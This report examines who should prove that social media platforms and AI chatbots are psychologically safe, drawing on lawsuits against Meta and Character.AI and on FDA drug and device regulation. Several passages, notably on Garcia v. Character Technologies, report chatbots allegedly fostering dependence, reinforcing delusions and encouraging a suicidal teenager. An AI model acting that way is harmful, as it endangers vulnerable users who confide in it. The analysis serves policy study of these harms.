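A plain age limit is precautionary, but it doesn't really give companies a burden of proof, because they can't regain their 14-year-old users by publishing a trial that shows their platform is safe. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four years and now directs the Psychology of Technology Institute at the University of Southern California, offered British MPs an alternative on June 24, 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*, Iyer would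 presume that a platform with a certain combination of features is harmful to under-16s until the company removes them. The features include feeds that select posts for engagement, game-like rewards, autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so users never reach the end. Iyer said that Indonesia and Canada already tie their age limits to design features.

This burden is far easier to meet than a demand for proof about users' health. A company can show in an afternoon that its videos do not play automatically, but it would need a long trial to show that its product does not make users more depressed. An inspector can check the first kind of proof, and a small company can afford to provide it. Companies also have a reason to change their designs, since doing so would get their younger users back.

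But a platform could remove a listed feature such as infinite scroll and still introduce children to predators. A company with a harmless version of a listed feature would also have to remove it, rather than being allowed to prove it harmless. The approach therefore depends on listing the right features. Iyer told MPs that the harms are "so clear right now", but most of the research in the three American reports did not distinguish between platforms, let alone features. The evidence is more direct for some features than for others. Half of the teenage girls in a Pew survey said social media hurts their sleep, and a company could test whether overnight notifications contribute by turning them off for a random group of users. Iyer thinks companies should do this kind of research.

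### What the juries decided

In the Los Angeles case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230. On March 25, 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google-owned YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too.

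Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". But a substantial factor need not be the only one, or even the largest. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether social media harms the average teenager. They heard evidence about one woman's life and what the companies knew, which no survey can provide. Because they were judging one woman's case, their verdict is weak evidence about anyone else. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, also by Haidt and Rausch, acknowledges that the general evidence doesn't prove any particular plaintiff right.

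A day earlier, the jury in *New Mexico v. Meta* had reached its verdict in a suit the state brought under a 1970 consumer protection law. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services, and they set penalties of $375 million. They therefore had to consider what the company knew and told the public as well as what its products did. Studying the harm and publishing the results would have helped a company rebut the claim of concealment, though it might also have helped prove that the company knew about the harm.

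In the second phase of the case, a judge sitting without a jury found that Meta was a public nuisance (Moon, 2026, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*). The judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million, and to make changes that include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The changes would apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for making them (ABC News, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal.

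The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or algorithmic recommendations because doing so at Meta but not at its competitors would harm the company. A legislature could apply a rule like Iyer's to every platform. The $942 million is also a modest deterrent, since it is less than 2% of Meta's roughly $60 billion profit in 2025 (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). But Meta faces many more claims, including a federal lawsuit by 29 states.

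In May 2026 Meta settled a case brought by the Breathitt school district. Computer Weekly reports that the case had shown Meta knew addiction was "particularly salient for its youngest users". A settlement doesn't establish whether social media caused the alleged harm, so the case documents are more useful to others than the outcome.

### How far the comparison applies to chatbots

A social media company can blame much of what children see on the people who post it, but a chatbot company can't, because its own product writes the words. A chatbot company can also test its chatbot's replies in advance by having simulated users confide in it thousands of times, whereas Instagram can't know what a stranger will write to a 13-year-old next week. Both differences strengthen the case for making chatbot companies show how their products behave before release.

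Privacy also strengthens the case. Researchers can open a TikTok account and watch what the feed recommends, but they can't see what a chatbot has told a lonely teenager every night for a year. The company has those records, but Meta's experience suggests that a company may end research it dislikes and that outsiders may not find out for five years.

A chatbot also adapts to each user, which makes outside checks more necessary but makes it harder to prove safety completely before release. A feature list like Iyer's would work for daily streaks or unprompted messages, which are either present or absent. It would work less well for warmth or flattery, which every chatbot has to some degree, so a regulator would need an agreed test and a limit. The evidence about features is in some ways better for chatbots than for social media. Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues randomly varied warmth and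 agreeableness and found effects on attachment and social satisfaction, though not on average mental health.

Evidence of benefit weakens the case for keeping chatbots off the market. Haidt and Rausch set aside the benefits that teenagers report from social media, noting that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That is fair when judging whether a product is safe, but a decision to restrict it also has to account for what users would lose. Therabot and other therapy chatbots have relieved depression in randomized trials, so a ban that covered them could leave people ill. This argument is much weaker for companion chatbots, which have no comparable record, and every company is still responsible for collecting evidence.

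Much of the evidence against social media also doesn't apply to chatbots. Many of social media's best-documented harms come from other people, such as bullies, blackmailers and sexual predators, and a private conversation with a chatbot involves none of them. A teenager who gives up a chatbot also doesn't lose touch with classmates, as one who gives up Snapchat may. The argument that everyone must stop together is therefore weaker for chatbots. But the burden of proof is easier for a chatbot company to meet, because a trial on individuals captures more of a chatbot's effect than of a social network's.

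Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues warn in *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025) against repeating the weaknesses of social media research in studies of AI and young people. As critics of that research, they and their co-author Przybylski think poor methods led people to misunderstand the harms of social media. Haidt, on the other side of the debate, has complained that researchers rely on hours of use per day because only the platforms know what girls see. Some surveys of AI use already make a similar mistake by counting a homework question to ChatGPT and a romance on Character.AI as the same activity.

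Mansfield and colleagues recommend measured, incremental interpretation. That is good advice for researchers, but it doesn't settle whether companies may sell the product in the meantime. Companies could at least speed up the research. Facebook opened to one college after another, which created a natural experiment. In a study published in 2022, economists used the opening dates to show that symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook arrived at a college. A chatbot company that introduces a new feature in stages could make the same comparison before the feature reaches everyone.

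## Medicines and medical devices: prove safety before sale

A company that wants to sell a new antidepressant in the United States must first persuade the FDA that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Facebook faced no such test before it reached teenagers, and a chatbot faces one only if its maker offers it as a treatment. Medicines are the obvious model for anyone who wants chatbot companies to prove psychological safety in advance. Some medicines have psychological side effects, so regulators have decades of experience with harms like those that chatbots are alleged to cause.

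### How drug makers came to bear the burden

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company could legally have sold the same mixture as a "solution". The FDA could seize it only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

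The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect automatically, usually after 60 days, unless the agency objected, so a company could sell its drug if officials were still undecided by then.

Congress reversed that default in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Many women had taken the drug, a sedative, during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. Under the new law, no drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it, and companies had to show that it was safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it worked.

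The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938. Most stayed on sale while expert panels reviewed them, and by 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of more than 3,400 products ineffective. This review is a closer precedent for chatbots than the approval of a new drug, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. The review avoided taking treatments away from patients all at once, but it left some ineffective ones on sale for up to two decades.

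### What approval requires

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The trials may begin after 30 days if the agency doesn't object and an ethics board has approved them. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people to look for a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs of benefit and common side effects. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to 3,000 patients.

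FDA scientists then usually spend about ten months examining the results, often reanalyzing the data themselves. They also negotiate the label, which states who should take the drug and for what condition, and lists its warnings. After approval, the agency can require more studies, a power that Congress strengthened in 2007.

The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the use on the label, because testing cannot prove that a drug is harmless. Even if 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the risk of that injury could still be one in 1,000, by the statistical rule of three. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a fatal loss of white blood cells. The agency approved it in 1989, with regular blood tests, for patients whom other drugs had failed, because severe schizophrenia is also dangerous. It could not have approved clozapine if it required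 drugs to be harmless.

Weighing benefit against risk is harder for a general-purpose assistant because nobody has specified its intended emotional benefit. A company could count the hours that ChatGPT saves people on tax returns, but those people may not be the ones who become dependent or deluded. For emotional use, the company would have to name a benefit, such as relief from loneliness, and measure it among the people exposed to the risk.

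### Antidepressants and young people

In 2003, regulators in Britain and the United States began to suspect that antidepressants were making some young patients suicidal. The drug companies' own trials contained the evidence, but the trial records were hard to compare. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, had recorded some suicidal events in its trials of paroxetine as "emotional lability", a term that also covers sudden crying. The FDA had experts at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug.

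The agency then pooled 24 trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants.

No single trial was likely to reveal this. By the formula given earlier, researchers need about 1,140 people per arm to distinguish 4% from 2%, and these trials averaged about 180 people in total. The FDA could combine the trials because it had the companies' results and a common set of definitions. Chatbot researchers have no agreed list of harms, as Torous has noted, and companies don't have to share their trial results with anyone. A regulator could fix both problems without delaying the sale of any product.

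The drugs stayed on sale because they also helped. In a 2007 analysis, Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that for every 10 young people with depression who took an antidepressant, one more improved than would have on a placebo, while for about every 112 treated, one more had suicidal thoughts or behavior.

Researchers still dispute whether the warning did more harm than good. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that antidepressant prescriptions for young Americans had fallen by about 22% after the warnings, and that youth suicides had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came in 2005, after the rise in suicides. A 2014 study led by Christine Lu found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by almost a third and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%, but deaths by suicide did not change. Critics argued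 that poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts.

The warning could have had side effects of its own, and nobody had planned beforehand to measure them. A chatbot warning could likewise lead teenagers to return to friends and parents, or to switch to a worse chatbot. A regulator could create a comparison group by introducing the warning in some regions a few months before others.

The FDA later pooled 372 trials with nearly 100,000 adults. Antidepressants appeared to raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behavior in people under 25, make little difference in middle age and lower the risk after 65. In 2007 the agency extended its warning to young adults. Because risk can vary with age in this way, Kirk's reassuring average for British adults may not hold for teenagers.

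### Varenicline and the trial that removed a warning

Varenicline helps people stop smoking. Soon after the FDA approved it in 2006, patients and doctors began reporting depression, hostility and suicidal behavior. The reports were hard to interpret because giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood and irritability, and smokers already have more mental illness than other people. In 2009 the agency required a boxed warning anyway, along with a large trial. Pfizer, which made varenicline, ran the trial with GlaxoSmithKline, which made bupropion, another drug for quitting smoking with a similar warning.

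The trial, called EAGLES, randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. About half had a history of psychiatric illness. Among those without such a history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% of those on the placebo. Among those with a psychiatric history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA removed the warning in December 2016.

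Even EAGLES did not prove varenicline harmless. For people with a psychiatric history, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 percentage points fewer events with varenicline to 3.6 points more. The trial enrolled only people whose illness was stable, and it was far too small to detect a modest increase in suicides. But the drug more than doubled smokers' chances of quitting, and smoking kills many of them. A remaining risk of that size was worth accepting for varenicline, but might not be for a chatbot whose only benefit was entertainment.

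The case reports justified looking for harm but did not reliably show how much there was. For seven years, the warning may have discouraged some smokers from taking a drug that would have helped them quit. But the FDA had left the drug on sale and made the companies fund the study, so the warning did not have to be permanent. A chatbot regulator could do the same, with a deadline for strengthening or dropping the warning. That deadline should be much shorter than seven years because chatbots change several times a year.

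### How intended use keeps most chatbots out

The FDA can demand evidence before sale only for products within its legal authority. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), officials judge intent objectively, using evidence that may include what the maker says and how it designed and distributes the product. A chatbot is therefore a device if a company advertises it as a treatment for depression, but probably not if the company sells the same model as a friendly companion.

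Congress has also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. For some low-risk devices, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA gives the example of an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when they feel more anxious.

In January 2026 the FDA updated its policy on general wellness products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among the permitted examples. An app can therefore offer to help with stress but not to treat an anxiety disorder, though an anxious person might download either kind of app for the same reason. The psychologist Thomas Hull, speaking for Slingshot AI, told the FDA's advisers in 2025 that wellness chatbots such as the company's app Ash could remain low risk under the policy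 then in place. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, objected at the same meeting that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

The boundary between a dietary supplement and a drug is based on claims, so the wording on the bottle determines who bears the burden of proof. Under a 1994 US law, a company may sell a herbal pill that "supports a positive mood" without first proving that it works, and the FDA must show that the pill is unsafe before removing it from sale. If the company claimed that the same pill treats depression, it would have to get the pill approved as a drug.

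The FDA could try to infer intent from a chatbot's design. An assistant that asks about symptoms, suggests therapy exercises and remembers a user's panic attack from last week looks partly designed for treatment, even if it isn't advertised that way. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's purview. The agency has also been cautious about inferring intent from use. In 2021 it amended its rules to clarify that an authorized device doesn't acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows doctors use it in unapproved ways. That provision doesn't cover unauthorized chatbots, but a company would cite it.

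Even a chatbot that counts as a device would be reviewed differently from a drug. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device may only have to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route called 510(k). If there is no equivalent on the market, a low- or moderate-risk device can go through a process called De Novo.

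Some mental health software has completed this process. By November 2025 the FDA had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. In October 2026 it cleared another, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which include loss of motivation and emotional expression. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that the app's maker had supporting results from a phase 3 trial.

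As of September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI for any medical purpose, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. GAO reported in November that the FDA had still not authorized a chatbot for mental health care.

### A hypothetical therapy chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence a hypothetical prescription chatbot should need. The chatbot was built on a large language model and intended for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the FDA's scenario had consistently refused to see a therapist but was willing to try software.

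The committee wanted better evidence than most therapy chatbots have. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members asked for:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which is what the Therabot trial used;
- participants who resemble real patients, with as few exclusions as possible;
- measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms;
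- a count of the emergencies that the chatbot missed;
- testing in stages, starting under a clinician's supervision.

A fair comparison is hard to design. The FDA usually expects a sham version that matches the product in everything except the therapeutic element, because many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo. The sham for a chatbot might be another chatbot that talks pleasantly about hobbies. But that could relieve loneliness too, so a trial might find little difference between two chatbots that both helped. A third group with no chatbot would show whether both had helped.

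The committee wanted the company to monitor the chatbot after release for declining performance, overuse and unapproved uses. Clinicians and patients would need a clear way to report injuries. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also records advice that prescribers be able to see how patients were using the chatbot, and that labels include crisis information, warnings about overuse and a statement that the AI is not a human therapist.

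The FDA then asked about riskier versions of its hypothetical chatbot. The first would be sold without a prescription to people with diagnosed depression, the next would diagnose and treat people who had never seen a clinician, and the last would treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression, and only with strong evidence that the chatbot worked as well without supervision as with it. For unsupervised diagnosis, the committee wanted close agreement with clinicians and extensive randomized trials.

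A company could feasibly collect some of that evidence. To show that the unsupervised chatbot was no more than 0.2 SD worse than the supervised one on depression scores, it would need about 390 people per arm, assuming the two were in fact equal. Showing that the unsupervised version missed no more suicides would take a far larger trial, for the reasons given earlier.

The committee considered the final scenario the riskiest. It resembles what people already do when they tell ChatGPT that they feel sad and ask what is wrong. The committee's chair had said at the start that the meeting would not focus on such widely available tools. A company could let this use continue without asking permission, even though asking would require it to meet the highest standard of evidence the committee described.

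Members were even more cautious about anyone aged 21 or younger. They called for large pediatric trials, continuous supervision by clinicians and limits on use, and were strongly uncomfortable with selling to this group without a prescription. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further, saying minors shouldn't use autonomous AI therapy until companies had proved it safe and effective in adults. The antidepressant results suggest that even this wouldn't be enough, since a product can be safe for adults and still harm some teenagers.

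### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, sets out ideas for public comment and does not change any rules. The agency suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and by what could happen if someone relied on an incorrect output. A chatbot that explains a breathing exercise would score low on both, while one that decided on its own whether a suicidal patient needed an ambulance would score high.

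This approach works better for single mistakes than for gradual harms. A chatbot might make someone dependent, or strengthen a delusion, through thousands of replies that each look harmless, even if none is incorrect or tells the user to do anything. For emotional uses, the FDA would also have to rate the effects of a long relationship with the chatbot.

The agency is considering testing these devices in roughly the way medical boards test doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two parts. Standard benchmarks would check a device's knowledge and safety behavior. The company would then confirm the results clinically, perhaps by having actors play patients or by running the device alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment. Neither method follows patients over months of use.

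The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The varenicline case suggests that the trade can work if the follow-up study is compulsory and has a comparison group. Without those conditions, a company could release a product on weaker evidence and have little reason to fill the gaps later.

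Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not address which chatbots count as devices. The discussion paper therefore does not change how most emotional use is regulated. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The agency received hundreds of comments by the October 19 deadline, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Its device center also says it is preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

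### Patients before authorization

Some patients can get generative AI therapy without waiting for the FDA to authorize it. Under the TEMPO pilot, the agency can agree not to enforce certain requirements while a company collects data from real patients. The pilot is tied to a Medicare program that pays for managing chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to devices without potential for serious risk, used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The agency expects to select up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

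One early participant in the FDA pilot is Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, said the company had submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

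TEMPO lets patients use a device before it is authorized, but the company still bears the burden of proof. It must show in advance that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help, report problems while patients use it, and eventually apply for authorization. This is a sensible compromise for a supervised product that serves people who might otherwise get no therapy.

But the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, and doesn't mention a comparison group. People often start treatment when they feel worst, so many of Limbic's patients would probably improve anyway. Companies may also ask the agency to waive its rules on informed consent and ethics boards, which seems hard to justify when the purpose is partly to find out whether a treatment is safe. The FDA would learn much more from the pilot if some patients, with their consent, were randomly assigned to start a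 few months later or to receive a different kind of support.

### Australia's rule for general assistants

The TGA, Australia's medicines and devices regulator, also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it explains what the maker must do when people use the product for something else. In its example, a developer releases a language model to give consumers general information, then discovers that people are getting diagnoses and treatment strategies from it. The developer must either add controls that prevent the model from giving health advice, or stop supplying it and seek approval for the new use.

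This gives the company a burden of proof because of what it knows, even if it never mentions health in its advertising. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that people discuss mental illness with ChatGPT, since in October 2025 it published its own estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in a given week. But a rule based on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to find out how people use their chatbots. A regulator would do better to require every large chatbot company to measure such use, so that none could avoid the burden by claiming not to know.

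Australia's rule probably covers only some emotional uses of chatbots. Software counts as a medical device there if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate a disease, injury or disability. The TGA's examples include chatbots that suggest or deliver treatment to consumers. An assistant that tells a user she has depression and sets out a six-week therapy plan would probably qualify, but one that keeps a widower company every evening probably wouldn't, because loneliness isn't a disease. An assistant that comforts a depressed user without mentioning depression falls somewhere in between. The harm could be greatest in conversations that look least like medicine, such as a romance with a companion chatbot or a shared theory about the universe.

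The rule's remedies are also blunt. If a company blocked every conversation about mental illness, it could cause the harm from abrupt refusal that Ni and Yang describe. It might instead stop the assistant from diagnosing people or planning their treatment, but still let it listen and help them find care. That would probably satisfy the TGA's example, but the company would not have to prove that the listening is safe.

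### Delay, cost and unregulated rivals

Companies object to premarket review because it is slow and expensive, and small ones suffer most. Woebot closed its therapy app in June 2025, and Darcy largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to pay, but delay does harm patients if the product works. That is a reason to make review quicker, though it doesn't show that a particular chatbot works.

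Requiring approval may make a product harder to improve. If a company had to repeat a one-year trial for every update, it might keep using an old model that handled suicidal users worse than a new one. The FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. This suits planned adjustments, such as a better crisis detector, but is less suitable when the supplier of the underlying model replaces that model, since the new one may behave in ways nobody planned for.

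Abrams also worried that companies could use FDA authorization to defend themselves when injured people seek redress. This worry has some basis, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's safety. A company that has met its burden of proof before sale might face a weaker one afterwards, even if the original trials were too small to detect the injury.

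Unmet need is a stronger objection. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that such tools help most when people are receiving no other care. This raises *B* in the earlier formula (the loss from restricting a harmless product), and with it the probability of harm needed to justify a restriction, but only if the product helps. Committee members also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while others got human therapists, and weak evidence that the chatbots work would make that worse.

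The most serious problem is that the burden of proof falls on the wrong products. A chatbot that experts build for depression and test in a trial needs authorization, but an assistant that millions of depressed people use doesn't, and it can change every week. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". If regulators keep Therabot off the market until its evidence is perfect, many people who would have used it will talk to ChatGPT instead and may be worse off.

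Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, warned the FDA against rigid rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or a prescription. But lighter rules for therapy chatbots would not cover general-purpose assistants. It would make more sense to require some evidence from any company whose chatbot many people use for emotional support, and to reserve full medical review for chatbots that claim to treat an illness. An assistant's maker could then keep selling it while running the kind of study that the FDA required for varenicline.

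## Consumer products: recalls, lawsuits and proof after injury

A company can sell a new toaster in the United States without getting anyone's approval first. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household goods, can set safety standards, but most of the law applies after a product goes on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the commission within 24 hours. The company and the commission then usually agree on a recall, and anyone the toaster has burned can sue.

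Assistants and companion chatbots also go on sale without approval, but the duties to report and recall probably don't cover them. The commission's founding law applies to an "article" sold to consumers, a word that fits a physical object better than software on a remote server. A teddy bear with a chatbot inside would count, and a laboratory must test children's products before sale. But those tests cover hazards such as lead and small parts, not what the bear might tell a child.

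The commission can impose a safety standard only if it finds the standard reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk" of injury. Courts weigh the severity and likelihood of the injury against what the rule would cost makers and users, much as the earlier formula compares *H* with *B*. The commission has to supply the evidence. In 1983 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's ban on a foam insulation containing formaldehyde, partly because the commission's estimate of the cancer risk relied on one experiment with rats. The European Union's chemicals law has the opposite default. Under its rule of "no data, no market", companies can't sell more than small quantities of a substance until they have registered safety data.

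### What an injured user has to prove

Without a regulator to check the product first, much depends on lawsuits. The injured user normally bears the burden of proof and must show that each part of the claim is "more likely than not" true. In a defect case, the user must show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Liability is called strict because the user doesn't have to show that the company was careless. Users often add a negligence claim, which requires them to show that the company had a duty to take care and was careless.

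The law treats cars and chairs as products, but usually not ideas and words. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A chatbot is software that a company designed, like the controls of a car, but it injures people mainly through words, like the guide.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Most people expect a chatbot to make mistakes, but not to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and many states require the user to identify a reasonable alternative design. That may be easier with chatbots than with most machines, because a company can often make the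 same model less flattering. Ibrahim's team compared an agreeable version of a chatbot with a neutral one.

Under a 1978 decision of the California Supreme Court, a user who shows that a product's design caused an injury can require the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California, so if the users prove causation, the company might have to justify ChatGPT's warmth or memory to a jury.

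A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The user must then show that a warning would have prevented the injury, which is hard if nobody would have read it. A parent might say that she would have deleted the app if she had known about the risk, and the company might reply that she never looked at its other warnings.

### General and specific causation

In law, general causation is whether a product can cause a kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's injury. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but a particular smoker's lung cancer might have come from asbestos. Matias and Penney (2025), in *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation*, examine why courts struggle to connect the two. Prithvi Iyer (2025) explains in *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*, a summary of their work, that the difficulty is applying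 statistics about patterns to cases about individuals. Matias and Penney advise lawyers to build a chain of evidence, as environmental lawyers do, with different experts on the general and the specific harm.

Such a chain could let a user win even when the statistics alone would favor the company. As in the earlier suicide example, a chatbot that raised the risk of an illness by half would account for only a third of the cases among its users. Now suppose that a transcript shows the chatbot proposing a delusion that the user later adopted, and that such a transcript is four times as likely if the chatbot caused the illness as if it didn't. The odds that the chatbot was the cause would rise fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1, a probability of two-thirds, so the user would win.

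Nobody has measured either of those numbers for chatbots. An expert witness would have to estimate them, and judges can exclude experts whose methods seem unreliable.

Specific causation is even harder to prove when a user dies by suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, so they did not consider a defendant's wrong the legal cause of the death, with exceptions such as when a hospital or jail had custody of the person. Suicide also usually has several causes, such as an illness, a loss and a quarrel. Doctors can check whether a living user's delusion fades once the conversations stop, but no such test is possible after a death. The transcript may be the best record of the person's last weeks, but it leaves out anything the person didn't type.

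### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued its two founders and Google, where they had worked on similar technology. According to her complaint, he began using the app in April 2023 and spent much of his time with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his problems to social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024, and he found it five days later. In his last exchange, a character he believed he loved asked him to come home to her.

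In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed on May 20, 2025. To decide this, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her order doesn't establish any of them. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks, characters with human mannerisms, and no way for users to report problems or screen out indecent content. Conway also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

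This distinction between design and ideas works well for a missing age check but less well for a chatbot's manner. A developer who trains a model to be affectionate is designing it, but users experience that design only as words. The judge reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, the design defects had made them possible. At a trial, the company could have replied that its design also allowed millions of harmless conversations.

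Garcia admitted that the defendants had never had custody of her son. The judge nevertheless found that she had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The judge also let claims continue that Google had supplied a component and knowingly assisted. A claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia failed.

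A jury would then have had to decide what caused the death. The company could have pointed to the diagnosis and the confiscated phone, and Garcia to the final messages. The diagnosis could also have helped Garcia, since by her account it came after months on the app and might have been partly a result of using it.

On January 7, 2026, before the case reached a jury, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records, found that Garcia's case and three other families' suits were dismissed "with prejudice" in October 2026, so the families can't bring the same claims again. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not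 in the court record. If the app had been a space heater, its maker might also have had to report the settlements to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission requires a report when three suits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in settlements or wins for plaintiffs within a set two-year period.

The order has still been influential. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its note on the case *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. But other judges don't have to follow one trial court's preliminary ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

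### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, three days before Garcia's final dismissal. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that, besides the lawsuits, the company had more than $50 million in debt, which it attributed to high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also describes the company as burning through cash.

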